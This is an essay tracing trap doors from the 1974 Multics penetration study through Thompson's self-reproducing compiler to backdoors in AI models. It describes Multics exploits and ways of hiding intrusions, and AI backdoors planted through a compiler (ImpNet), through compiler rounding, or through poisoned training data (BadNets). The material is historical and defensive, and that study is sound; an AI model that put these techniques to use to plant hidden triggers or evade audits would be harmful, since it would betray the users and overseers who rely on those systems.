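# Karger and Schell's 1974 Multics Security Evaluation and Backdoors in AI Models

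## Why did the Air Force attack Multics, and how did its team get in?

In 1972 and 1973 two US Air Force officers, Second Lieutenant Paul Karger and Major Roger Schell, led a team that broke into Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. An operating system is the program that runs a computer and controls what every other program on it may do. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) described the break-in and the hidden code they had planted during it. They called such code a trap door, meaning code that lies dormant until the person who planted it supplies a trigger, such as a password. They also described a trap door they had not built, which would hide in the tools programmers use to make software and would survive a complete rebuild. Machine-learning researchers now study a similar idea, the backdoor, which is behaviour that an AI model shows only when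 a chosen trigger appears in its input.

### The Pentagon's problem

Multics began in 1965 as a "computer utility", a large machine at MIT from which many customers would draw computing power. Some of those customers might be rivals, so the designers made security a goal from the start. Van Vleck, who worked on Multics and wrote part of its login software, says in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that anyone who could run a program on the other systems of the mid-1960s could take over the whole machine. By the early 1970s Honeywell was selling Multics. In *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D*, Schell told the historian Yost (2012) about a full-page Wall Street Journal advertisement that presented the system as a safe place for a company's most sensitive data.

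The Air Force Data Services Center, which ran computers for the Pentagon, had a use for a system like that. Its users in the Office of the Secretary of Defense handled Top Secret material, while the air staff handled Secret material. The center wanted both groups on one machine, with the Top Secret users able to read Secret files but the air staff unable to read Top Secret ones. No operating system of the time could enforce such a rule. The armed forces therefore ran each computer at one classification level at a time, cleared every user for the most secret material on it, and slowly purged every device before changing levels. An expert panel put the extra cost at perhaps $100 million a year for the Air Force alone.

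In February 1972 an Air Force study identified Multics as a candidate. The Air Force proposed a joint project to strengthen it, but Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. Karger and Schell wrote in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that they attacked the system to show that it needed significant improvement. The attack was therefore partly a negotiating move, but this hardly weakens the findings, since whether a break-in works doesn't depend on the motive for it.

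### What stood in the way

Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read. Most of the Multics source code was in PL/I. A compiler translates source code into object code, the instructions that the processor carries out. Hardly anyone reads object code, and someone can add a trap door directly to it without changing the source.

Multics kept both programs and data in segments, blocks of storage with their own permissions. Each segment had an access control list of the users who could read, write or execute it. When a user's program asked for a segment, the supervisor (the core of the operating system) checked the user's identity against the list and set a few bits in a descriptor, a small record that the processor consulted each time the program later referred to the segment. This protection worked only if the supervisor identified the user correctly and only the supervisor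 could write to its own records.

Rings were meant to guarantee the second. Multics had eight rings, or levels of privilege, numbered from 0 to 7, and the supervisor ran in ring 0, the most privileged. A program in an outer ring could not access ring 0's data and had to call the supervisor through one of a fixed set of entry points. The Honeywell 645 processor that Multics ran on at the time had no circuitry for rings, so Multics imitated them in software by keeping eight sets of descriptors for every user. Its successor, the 6180, had rings in hardware but came too late for the main study.

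### The exercise

A small in-house team did the evaluation part-time from March 1972 to June 1973, with support from the MITRE Corporation, which did systems engineering for the Air Force. Van Vleck remembers that the team called itself Project ZARF, after a plastic holder for disposable coffee cups.

The team set out to find one weakness in each of the hardware, the software and the operating procedures, and to show that an attacker could use each one, rather than to catalogue every hole. To test the hardware, they wrote a program called the Subverter, which kept trying forbidden operations in case a failing component let one through. They found instead that the processor's "execute" instruction skipped the access check under certain conditions.

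The team developed its attacks on the Air Force's own Multics machine at the Rome Air Development Center in New York State. It then moved to MIT's system, which was more up to date and was used by the Multics developers. Schell told Yost that the team's MIT account was essentially an ordinary paying customer's. Rehearsing at Rome was part of the demonstration because, as Karger and Schell pointed out, an attacker who has already made all the mistakes on a duplicate machine leaves the defenders of the real one only a single odd event to notice, and may erase the traces before anyone reacts.

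The contracts for computer time stated that the Air Force would use it for security testing, and the team had a rule to do no real harm. The team kept its program listings and the deciphered passwords in a safe approved for Top Secret papers, and the report did not appear until Multics programmers had fixed the flaws it described.

### A pointer that moved

The most instructive software flaw was in how the supervisor, running in ring 0, handled requests. When a user's program called a supervisor routine that returned an answer, the program passed a pointer, the address where the supervisor should write that answer. Because the supervisor could write almost anywhere, a malicious user could pass the address of something that only the supervisor was allowed to alter, and the supervisor would overwrite it.

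The designers had foreseen this. Before a ring 0 routine ran, another program followed each pointer to its segment and checked whether the caller had permission to use that segment. If not, it rejected the call. But the ring 0 routine then followed the same pointer again when it was ready to write.

The 645 had an addressing mode, ordinarily used for stepping through a table, in which following a pointer changed it so that the next reference led somewhere else. The attacker built a pointer that led first to a harmless segment of the attacker's own. The checking program followed the pointer, found nothing wrong and approved the call, but its check had also changed the pointer. When the supervisor routine followed the pointer again, it led to data that the user had no right to access, and the routine wrote there with ring 0 privileges.

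Programmers now call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and it still occurs regularly. The Multics design followed a sound principle, that ring 0 should check everything it receives from outside, but the program that did the checking did not account for one kind of pointer.

The team turned a single illicit write into two general tools, one to read ("dump") protected memory and one to alter ("patch") it. They also wrote a version of both tools that relied on a different flaw, in the protection of a register that pointed to the stack, where running programs keep their working data.

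### Becoming someone else

Karger and Schell describe how to impersonate another user in a part of their report headed "Forging the Non-Forgeable User Identification". Multics established a user's identity once, at login, by asking for a password. It then kept the user's name in a ring 0 segment belonging to that session and compared this stored name with the access lists. The team could overwrite this name with the patch tool. The attacker logged in under a real account, changed the stored name to a system administrator's, and gained the administrator's access without the administrator's password or a second login that could be recorded.

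The segment held two copies of the name, one for comparison with access lists and one for printing in messages to the machine's operator. The team changed only the first, which made the attack even safer for the attacker, because if a fault sent a message to the operator's console, the message still showed the name of the person who had really logged in.

As another safeguard, Multics recorded when each segment was last used and last modified. A very low-level part of the system kept these dates, and bypassing it was nearly impossible, so the team let it update the dates and then reset them to hide the intrusion. Multics had a routine for setting the dates by hand, because a segment restored from a backup tape should keep its original dates. The attacker noted the dates, took on an identity with access to the segment, read or changed the contents, called the routine to restore the old dates,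 and returned to the original identity.

The team had little use for passwords when it could already do all this, but it took the password file anyway. Van Vleck's code scrambled each password by treating it as a number, squaring it and throwing away some of the digits. Reversing this took a few hundred guesses at most, and would have taken fewer if a bug in the PL/I compiler hadn't caused large numbers to be squared incorrectly.

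The file proved useful for a demonstration. Schell told Yost that a Honeywell vice-president came with staff to Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, where Karger, connected to the MIT machine, typed a command and printed out one visitor's password. Honeywell's system administrator objected that the team had probably found it in MIT's rubbish. Schell asked the administrator to log in, choose a new password and give it to the vice-president on a slip of paper. Karger printed that password too. Schell was recalling this some forty years later, and conceded that there was "a bit of orchestrated drama" in it. Van Vleck also recalls receiving a slip with his own password on it, but in a Honeywell conference room, which may have been another occasion. Schell said Honeywell then agreed to pay half the cost of improving Multics.

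### Cheap, but for whom?

Karger and Schell calculated that the attacks took 257 man-hours (about six and a half weeks' work for one person) and $1,560 of computer time. Forging an identity took 15 of those hours.

The figures were low enough to raise suspicion, and a rumor spread that the team had succeeded only because its leaders had privileged access. Schell and Karger had both belonged to MIT's Multics development team, Schell as a doctoral student and Karger as an undergraduate, but in their 2002 reply they said they had left it months before anyone considered the study. They also said they had used no privileged accounts at MIT or on Honeywell's own Multics system in Phoenix, where the Air Force also bought time. They did use such accounts at Rome and at the Pentagon, to show that an attacker could rehearse on a duplicate system and to confirm that one of their trap doors had reached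 a customer. Knowledge of the code was not limited to insiders, because any user of the MIT machine could read the Multics source.

Schell's experience did give the team an advantage. As a student he had rewritten the program that starts Multics, and he had already found at least one flaw that gave total control of the system. The 257 hours don't include the years it took him to learn this. A stranger with the same source code would surely have needed longer. But the Air Force was worried about foreign intelligence services, which could train people for a year or two, so the extra time needed would not have made Multics safe from them.

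### The verdict

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not "certifiably secure" and that the Pentagon could not use it as an open system, serving people without clearances alongside people with Top Secret ones. They also judged its design significantly better than any rival's and considered it fit, with some improvements, for what they called a benign environment, where every user had at least a Secret clearance. Multics could not hold off a determined attacker in either setting, so its suitability depended on how much the Air Force could trust the users.

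The improvements went ahead. Honeywell's engineers had predicted that controls for Secret and Top Secret data would make every job take four times as long. Schell told Yost in an interview that the finished version ran slightly faster than the standard one because the programmers had tidied up the code as they worked. He said the Pentagon installed it.

For open use, however, Karger and Schell wanted Multics rebuilt around a security kernel, a core small enough for someone to prove it correct. They argued that a "tiger team" of experts who test a system by attacking it can show that holes exist, but can never prove that none are left. Repairing the known flaws would not be enough either, because an attacker who had once been inside could have left a trap door that would keep working after the repairs.

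## What trap doors did the team plant, and why did nobody notice?

Karger and Schell planted two trap doors to learn whether Honeywell's own checks would catch them and, if not, whether Honeywell would ship them to customers. They put one in Multics on the old 645, where it stayed because Honeywell was phasing that machine out. They put the other in the software for the new 6180, and Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon.

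### Ways in

Karger and Schell sorted trap doors by when an attacker plants them. During development, a programmer may be an enemy agent, or an outsider may break into the programmers' computer and change the unfinished software. MIT's Multics machine was an obvious target. During distribution, an attacker can intercept and alter an update, or send the customer a fake one on forged stationery. During installation and operation, an attacker can alter the copy at the customer's site, including the code that starts the machine.

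By 2002 Karger and Schell could cite real cases of each. Someone had recently put a Trojan horse (a program that does its stated job but also secretly does something harmful) into copies of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines. Boot-sector viruses, which take hold as a computer starts up, were common. For development, they cited "Easter eggs", jokes that programmers hide in commercial products and that appear only when someone enters an unlikely key or password. Easter eggs do no damage, but managers had not approved most of them, so they are decent evidence that a programmer can get unauthorized code past a company's testers.

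The attacker also has to choose between changing the source code and changing the object code. Finding a change to the object code requires comparing that code bit by bit with the compiler's output, but the change disappears when anyone recompiles the routine. A change to the source code survives recompiling, but any programmer can read it, so it has to be a subtle alteration to something complicated. The attacker must also make it in every copy of the source, or a simple comparison program will show the difference.

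The Air Force knew that trap doors could be hidden in object code. Its contract required Honeywell to hand over the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the whole system itself. Recompiling removes trap doors from object code but not from source code, and Karger and Schell saw that a trap door in the compiler could defeat it too.

Karger and Schell also proposed, but did not plant, a trap door triggered by typed input. Some people at the time thought that a very restricted program, such as one that let users look up records but not write programs, could be safe on an otherwise weak system. Karger and Schell answered that an attacker could alter the part of the supervisor that receives typing from terminals. It would handle ordinary typing as usual, but a particular, very unlikely string of characters would open a tool for reading and changing protected memory, no matter how restricted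 the user's program was. In 2002 they made the same point about intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a computer for signs of attack. If an attacker controls the underlying operating system, the attacker also controls what the detector can observe.

### A 72-bit key

The trap door they planted on the 645 was simpler. They added a few instructions to the object code of `check$device_name`, a supervisor routine. If a call to the routine contained a certain 72-bit key, the instructions let the caller read or write any word in ring 0. Without the key, the routine worked normally.

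The team could already read and write ring 0 with its dump and patch tools, but those relied on flaws that Honeywell was going to repair. The trap door would keep working after the repairs as long as its own instructions stayed in place. To insert it, the team prepared the new instructions, used a forged identity with permission to change the stored object code, patched the file, and restored its old modification date. The team had first put the trap door in a different routine, but moved it because Multics programmers were about to recompile that routine and would have unknowingly erased the trap door.

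Karger and Schell estimated that planting the trap doors took 18 man-hours and $80 of computer time, about 7% of the hours and 5% of the money spent on all the attacks. The team already had its other tools. A newcomer would have to spend time and money on those too, though the total was still small.

### The trap door that Honeywell shipped

On the 6180 the team chose `hcs_$set_ring_brackets_` for its trap door. Ring brackets are three numbers attached to each segment that determine which rings may write to it, run it or call it. A user who could set them freely could make their own program run in ring 0. The team planted the trap door in the development system at MIT and later confirmed that it had arrived on the Air Force's 6180 in the Pentagon basement. The team had disarmed it, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous.

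They also briefly hinted at the trap door in the 1974 report, but by their account nobody found it until about a year after publication. General Motors, which ran Multics in Detroit, was then doing an intensive security audit, and the altered routine returned an error message that made no sense.

People who worked at the General Motors site tell the story differently on Multicians, a website about the history of Multics. Harry Quackenboss remembers Honeywell's development laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, calling to ask for a test of a command named "srb" with the values 8, 8 and 8. The name suggests that the command set ring brackets, and since the rings ran only from 0 to 7, a sound routine should have rejected those values. Quackenboss then learned that someone had patched the supervisor. In this version, the laboratory knew first and told the customer. The two accounts could both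 be true if the auditors had reported the strange error and the laboratory was calling back to check, but neither mentions that, and Quackenboss admits to a "fuzzy recollection". Both accounts describe the patch as harmless. Quackenboss recalls that it reported giving ring 0 brackets but did not actually give them to anyone.

Fred Zemmin, who also worked at the site, recalls that an article about the affair alarmed General Motors managers. His team calmed them by explaining that the Air Force had altered source code from MIT, whereas General Motors built its system from ready-made object code. This reassurance was probably unfounded, because Karger and Schell say their trap doors were patches to object code. If so, building from object code is how General Motors would have received one.

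Van Vleck wrote that "No back door was ever discovered in any 6180 Multics." That might be true of working trap doors, but it is hard to accept literally, because Karger and Schell, and separately Quackenboss, describe a patch that Honeywell's customers were running on the 6180. Quackenboss also remembers discussions about how to notify customers and get a corrected version to them.

In 2002 Karger and Schell wrote that they had left no trap doors behind when the analysis ended, but one turned up at a customer's site a year after their report. Perhaps they did not count a disarmed trap door, or regarded their work on the 6180 as still in progress. For several years, the people running the MIT machine contacted them after unexplained crashes, in case a forgotten trap door was responsible.

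### Why testing didn't find them

Someone who tests `check$device_name` with ordinary requests gets correct answers, and could set off the trap door only by guessing its key. There are 2^72 possible keys, or about 4.7 × 10^21. At a million guesses a second, far more than the 645 could have made, trying them all would take about 150 million years, and finding the right one would take half that on average. A test of a billion random keys would have about one chance in five trillion of success. Each bit the attacker adds to the key doubles the number of keys to search.

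For this reason Karger and Schell called ordinary testing and friendly hacking "utterly useless" against code with a secret trigger. They didn't mean such testing was always useless, and by then Karger was working for a team of ethical hackers at IBM.

The arithmetic applies only to a tester who waits for the trap door to open. A defender can also compare copies of the object code or notice a side effect. According to Karger and Schell, an incorrect error message gave away the trap door on the 6180. A more careful attacker might have avoided producing it.

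Reading the code works better than guessing keys, and it does find unintentional mistakes. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* describes an audit that MIT researchers began in 1973, looking for more errors like the moving pointer that had let the Air Force team in. They found at least eight that an attacker could have used. In 1984 a government team spent between one and two person-years trying to break Multics again. It listed 106 possible flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70. Three-quarters of the confirmed flaws were of no use to an attacker, but five gave complete control of the system. Olin Sibert, a Multics specialist on the team, had been confident that it would find nothing serious, but he wrote a successful attack on the evening after the first meeting.

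The evaluators read a complete printed set of the listings page by page. The five worst flaws were all accidental programming errors. A patch made to the object code after compilation would not have appeared in the listings, so even this careful expert review is weak evidence that Multics contained no trap doors.

### A core small enough to prove

The security kernel that Karger and Schell wanted was to serve as a reference monitor, a combination of hardware and software that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions:

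- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for someone to prove it correct.

IBM's OS/360 broke the rule that every access must be checked, because IBM supplied a service tool that bypassed the checks. All the large operating systems of the day broke the rule about size.

A kernel of this kind helps protect against trap doors in two ways. Hidden code elsewhere in the operating system can get access only through the kernel, which blocks anything the current user isn't allowed to access. The proof guards against hidden code inside the kernel. Unlike testing, it covers every possible input, so it fails if even one of the 2^72 keys makes the kernel do something its specification forbids.

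Multics was a long way from this. In 1974, according to Van Vleck, its ring 0 held about 44,000 lines of code. Much of that code, such as the linker that connects a running program to the routines it calls, was there for speed and had nothing to do with security. Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force started a joint project to move such code out. Their prototypes suggested that they could cut ring 0 by about half, but that the system would be noticeably slower.

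In August 1976 the Air Force's Systems Command ordered an end to the service's computer-security work, including the kernel project. Karger and Schell thought this a bad mistake, since the project was going well, cost little by military standards and had support from users in the Army, Navy and Air Force. According to Van Vleck, though, turning the prototypes into a product without their loss of speed would have taken much more work, and Multics had no staff or money to spare, so the kernel might never have reached customers even without the order.

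Honeywell had the improved but unrestructured Multics evaluated instead. The National Computer Security Center, where Schell had been deputy director, graded operating systems from D up to A1 under a standard called the Orange Book. It gave Multics a B2 on September 1, 1985. For a B3, Honeywell would have had to remove the non-security code from ring 0, which had been the kernel project's goal. An A1 also required formal methods of design and verification. Sibert recalls that the center had tried to write the B2 requirements so that Multics could pass. Marvin Schaefer, one of the center's senior staff, says they expected more than one attack to succeed against a B2 Multics. The grade was respectable for its time, but it did not include the proof that Karger and Schell had asked for. The computer company Bull cancelled Multics nine months after the rating.

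### Proofs get cheaper

Other teams did build provable kernels, but for decades the work was too expensive for most software. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives the usual benchmark, a small kernel called seL4. Its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. At that rate, verifying the 1974 Multics ring 0 would have taken about a hundred person-years, and probably more, because the parts of a large program affect one another.

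AI has changed this in the past year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. The properties are narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points used for testing, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modeled computing environment, and show that a program exits normally without crashing or misusing memory. Proofs like these can remove many of the accidental flaws that let attackers in, but they would not necessarily expose a trap door, since a library could accept a secret password in addition to the real one without crashing and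 still pass.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) comes closest to what Karger and Schell had in mind. In it, Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the whole kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system that students use, in 102 days, with AI agents writing most of the proof. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. Nobody has to read the proof, because a separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step. People still had to decide what to prove and how to organize the proof, and the two researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The researchers also found 11 bugs in xv6.

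Their proof covers the finished object code, so it does not depend on trusting the compiler, and a patch like the one in `check$device_name` could not escape it by being absent from the source listing. The theorem guarantees that no user's program can corrupt the kernel's memory, which rules out a trap door for writing there. It does not yet guarantee that one program cannot obtain another's data, so a trap door that only read secrets might still get through. It also assumes that the processor behaves as its published model specifies, an assumption the 645 would have violated because it sometimes skipped its access check.

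## How did the compiler trap door pass from the report to Thompson and to machine learning?

Recompiling Multics from clean source would have removed the trap doors that Karger and Schell planted, but not one that an attacker had put in the PL/I compiler. Their report described an altered compiler that would add a trap door to the object code whenever it compiled a ring 0 module. The compiler was itself written in PL/I, so an existing version had to compile each new one. The attacker would therefore also make the compiler recognize its own source code and copy the alterations into the new version.

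The team did not build this compiler trap door. In 2002 Karger and Schell wrote only that their report had "pointed out the possibility". Other writers have sometimes been less exact. In the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Wheeler wrote that the Air Force evaluation and a later lecture by Ken Thompson "showed" that attackers can subvert compilers in this way. He was more exact in the second chapter, where he credited Karger and Schell with the first public description.

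Karger and Schell thought a compiler trap door would be much more complex than their others but still practical, at "perhaps five times" the cost listed in their report. It's unclear which cost they meant. Five times the cost of planting the trap doors would be 90 hours and $400 of computer time, while five times the cost of the whole exercise would be 1,285 hours and $7,800. A foreign intelligence service could have afforded either.

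### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, built a compiler trap door. He described it in October 1983 in his lecture accepting the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The published text, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), explains it in three stages.

The first stage is a program that prints its own source code. It stores its text once, as data, with a gap where the data itself belongs, because a full copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. It prints the text and fills the gap by printing the same data again. Thompson pointed out that a program like this can carry any amount of extra code along with it.

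In the second stage, Thompson showed that a compiler can contain something that appears nowhere in its source. His example was the C compiler, which is written in C. C programmers write certain unprintable characters as codes, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose someone wants to add `\v` for a vertical tab. They can't use `\v` to define it in the compiler's source, because the existing compiler would reject it. Instead they write 11, the character's standard code, then compile the compiler and install the result. They can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler translates `\v` as 11. The number is no longer in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the compiler used to build it.

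The third stage combines the two. Thompson altered the compiler so that it recognized the source of `login`, the program that checks passwords, and produced a version that also accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this. So he added a second alteration that recognized the source of the compiler itself and used the self-printing technique to insert both alterations. After compiling and installing this version once, he could restore the original source.

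### One clean recompilation

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that nobody had ever asked for the code. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, asked for it that September and ran it on a simulator of 1970s Unix. Cox (2023) reports in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* that the code was only 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. This suggests that the lower reading of the 1974 estimate was more accurate, although the Unix C compiler was much smaller than the Multics PL/I compiler.

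The file that Thompson altered came to 10,724 bytes when Cox compiled it with a clean compiler, and the version with the trap door came to 12,918 bytes. Cox installed the altered version and then recompiled the compiler from its original source, as a careful administrator would.

As the installed compiler read the clean source, its hidden code compared each line with three distinctive lines that Thompson had chosen from the compiler. Once all three had appeared in order, the hidden code identified the source as the compiler's own. It added two short instructions to the text passing through the compiler, so that the new version would also run the hidden code, and appended the full text of the hidden code from its stored copy. The compiler then translated the expanded text. The source file on the disk never changed, but the new compiler again came to 12,918 bytes and contained the trap door.

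Cox next recompiled `login`, also from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih". To avoid detection, Thompson had also made the hidden code add nothing when programmers asked the compiler to print the text it was about to translate.

The trap door's weakness is that it matches exact lines. If a programmer had happened to reword one of the three, the next recompilation would have produced a clean compiler. Wheeler calls this fragility, and warns that defenders can rely on it less than they might expect, because an attacker can include several triggers and attack several programs at once.

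### The trap door in use

Thompson tried the altered compiler on colleagues. According to Cox, who reconstructed the story from several tellings, he got another Bell Labs group, PWB, to copy it. The group later noticed that its compiler grew every time it compiled itself, because a mistake by Thompson added one byte to the stored text on each round. The programmers tinkered until they broke the self-reproducing part, apparently without ever working out what it was.

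Wheeler's dissertation said that nobody detected the attack, but his website, *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, now corrects this. A side effect revealed the trap door, just as an odd error message revealed the one that Honeywell shipped to its customers. Wheeler adds that relying on such luck would be unwise, since an attacker can easily check that a subverted compiler reproduces itself byte for byte.

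All the accounts that Cox collected agree that the compiler did not spread beyond PWB. But the code became public in July 2023, when a Unix historian published the full set of old tapes received from Ritchie in 1997, which included an unnoticed copy of Thompson's program.

### The "Unknown Air Force Document"

Thompson's code is much older than his lecture. The files are dated June 1975, and Cox found that the code could not have worked on the version of Unix released in June 1974, the same month as the Air Force report. Thompson must therefore have read the report and acted on it within about a year.

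Thompson wrote in the lecture that he had first read of such a Trojan horse in an Air Force critique of Multics. He cited it as "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers to help him identify it. Karger and Schell gave him a new copy of their report after the lecture appeared in print. According to them, he corrected the citation when *Unix Review* reprinted the lecture in November 1989.

Copies of the 1984 text with the old reference still circulate online, and a set of Cambridge course slides, *Reflections Trusting Trust*, prints that reference with the report's real title below it. The attack is usually called "trusting trust", after the lecture. Thompson was open about his debt to the report throughout, so the uneven credit seems to come mostly from the missing title and from his three-page lecture being much easier to read than a technical report about a discontinued computer.

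### Checking the compiler

Karger and Schell trace one government rule to their compiler passage. To earn Class A1 under the Orange Book, a manufacturer had to generate each new version of its system from source, using a compiler under strict configuration control. Under such control, every change must be approved and recorded. The official *A Guide to Understanding Configuration Management in Trusted Systems* explains that all grades from B2 up required this for the parts of a system that enforced security. Configuration control can protect a clean compiler from later tampering, but it cannot reveal a trap door that was there before the records began.

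Diverse double-compiling can. Henry Spencer, a programmer, proposed the idea in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail. Suppose a defender has a suspect compiler, X, and its source code, and also has an independent compiler, T, that there is good reason to trust. In the simplest case, where X is supposed to have compiled itself, the defender takes three steps:

1. Compile X's source with T. This gives a new compiler, Y.
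2. Compile X's source again, this time with Y. This gives another compiler, Z.
3. Compare Z with X, bit by bit.

If c(s, k) is the object code that compiler k makes from source s, the defender tests whether c(s, c(s, T)) is identical to X. If some other compiler produced X, the defender uses that compiler's source in step 1.

X and Y will differ because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions, but they should do the same thing. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will produce different object code for it, but both versions will print 4. A compiler's output is object code, so X and Y should produce identical object code when they compile the same source. On Thompson's Unix, the test should produce a clean file of 10,724 bytes to compare with the installed one of 12,918.

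The test assumes that T, the computer it runs on and the comparison program contain nothing that would affect the result. T may be slow or faulty, or even malicious in ways that do not affect the test, but it must support every language feature that X's source uses, including nonstandard ones. The compiler must also be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. Cox ran into a small violation of this when two of the altered compilers differed by six bytes because each contained the name of its own source file.

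Wheeler proved the method correct under these assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the large, widely used GCC. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for rebuilding a whole system from source, have since used the method. They got identical results on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC. As Wheeler says, this is only moderately reassuring because the three versions of GCC have much in common. The developers later also tried an unrelated compiler.

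Passing the test means the object code matches the source. Someone still has to read the source, because a trap door written there would also pass, but that is ordinary work for a programmer. Karger learned of the method before he died in 2010 and, according to Wheeler, was quite happy about it.

Few attackers have needed anything so elaborate. In 2015 someone persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, which put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps. Developers could have removed that code by rebuilding their apps with the genuine Xcode. Cox thinks nobody needs Thompson's technique today, because most people run programs without checking that they match any source code.

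### Compilers for neural networks

Machine learning has its own compilers. Developers usually describe a neural network as a graph of mathematical operations, with weights set during training. A deep-learning compiler turns the graph and weights into fast object code for a particular kind of processor.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered one of these compilers, the widely used TVM, to add a backdoor to the models it compiled. The backdoor was a small addition to the model's graph that checked each input for a trigger and, if it found one, replaced the model's answer with the attacker's. The training data, weights and original design were clean, so a defender who inspected them would have found nothing wrong.

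For images, the trigger was a pattern of very slight color changes in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, and each value held one bit of the pattern, for a total of 300 bits. That allows about 2 × 10^90 patterns, so guessing the right one is even more hopeless than guessing the 72-bit key on Multics. For text, the trigger was a pattern in the spacing of a repeated word. It had only about 22 bits, or some 4.8 million possibilities. No passage in Wikipedia happened to contain the pattern, but a tester who knew the scheme could try all the possible patterns.

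Clifford and colleagues reported that the trigger worked 100% of the time and that the models lost no accuracy on ordinary inputs. Both results follow from the design, because the compiler inserted an explicit test for the trigger, much like the test for a key in `check$device_name`, and the model did not have to learn anything.

In one compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a program of tens of thousands, and the researchers judged that a defender would probably miss it without knowing what to look for. Adding random noise to an image or compressing it might destroy the trigger, though an attacker could design a more robust one. The researchers concluded that the only real solution was to establish the provenance of everything that goes into a finished model, including the compiler.

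ImpNet corresponds only to the half of Thompson's attack that altered `login`. The malicious code stays in the source of the altered TVM, where a patient reader could find it, and recompiling the model with a clean TVM removes the backdoor. An attacker would have to rely on people downloading a ready-made compiler or compiled model, or get the code past the compiler's maintainers. Getting it past the maintainers may be easier than it sounds. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, cite an experiment in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious addition to a model's graph.

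### Backdoors from an honest compiler

An attacker may not have to tamper with the compiler. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) exploited the fact that computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) equals 0.6. Deep-learning compilers rearrange and merge calculations to save time, so a compiled model's results differ very slightly from the original's. When the researchers tried three compilers on random test images, these differences never changed the model's choice of label.

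They then built models that magnified the difference when a trigger was present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors did not flag the models. After compilation with an official, unmodified compiler, the trigger worked every time, and the compiled models gave the same labels as the originals on ordinary inputs. This held for six models, three compilers and two kinds of processor.

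Diverse double-compiling would not detect this attack, because the compiler's object code matches its source. The attack is more like the moving pointer that let the Air Force team into ring 0, because in both cases what passed the check differed slightly from what the computer then used. This is a reason to test the compiled model as well as the original.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found what they call natural triggers in 31 of them. These are inputs on which a model was almost evenly split between two answers, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one it gave. The result shows that compiling a model can change its answers, but "backdoor" is a loose term for this because nobody had planted anything in these models.

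### Whom the AI papers credit

*ImpNet* opens by asking whether the model a developer deploys is the one they designed, and says Thompson demonstrated in 1984 that they can't be sure. His lecture is its first reference. Childress and colleagues likewise write that Thompson's "classic" lecture foreshadowed attacks through machine-learning compilers. They also cite Wheeler, who credits the 1974 Air Force report. His first paper on the subject, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), lists the report ahead of Thompson's lecture and cites pages 51 and 52. Cox credits the report too. But Wheeler and Cox were writing about conventional compilers, and two AI papers are too few to show whom the field credits.

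The remedy in *ImpNet* is closer to the Air Force's approach than to Thompson's lecture. Clifford and colleagues want a compiler whose history a user can check, which is roughly what Class A1 required of manufacturers. Thompson offered no technical defense. He advised people not to trust code they had not written themselves, and spent the rest of his conclusion criticizing the press for making heroes of teenage hackers.

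## Do backdoors in a model's weights behave like the 1974 trap doors?

ImpNet's altered compiler added an explicit test for the trigger without changing the model's weights. Most research on AI backdoors concerns backdoors that the model learns instead. The attacker interferes with the training so that it produces weights that respond to the trigger, and nobody writes an instruction to test for it.

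### Stickers on stop signs

Developers train a neural network by showing it labeled examples and gradually adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. In data poisoning, an attacker slips in extra examples, so training adjusts the weights to fit those too.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put a backdoor in a network that recognizes US traffic signs. They copied pictures of stop signs, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to each copy, labeled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the originals and the copies together. When a stop sign had the square, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign about 90% of the time. On ordinary signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network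 labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A customer who tested this network on ordinary pictures would have found no backdoor and accepted it, and ordinary requests would not have exposed the altered Multics routine either. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so many users pay another company to do it or download a finished model. Gu and colleagues called this arrangement the model supply chain.

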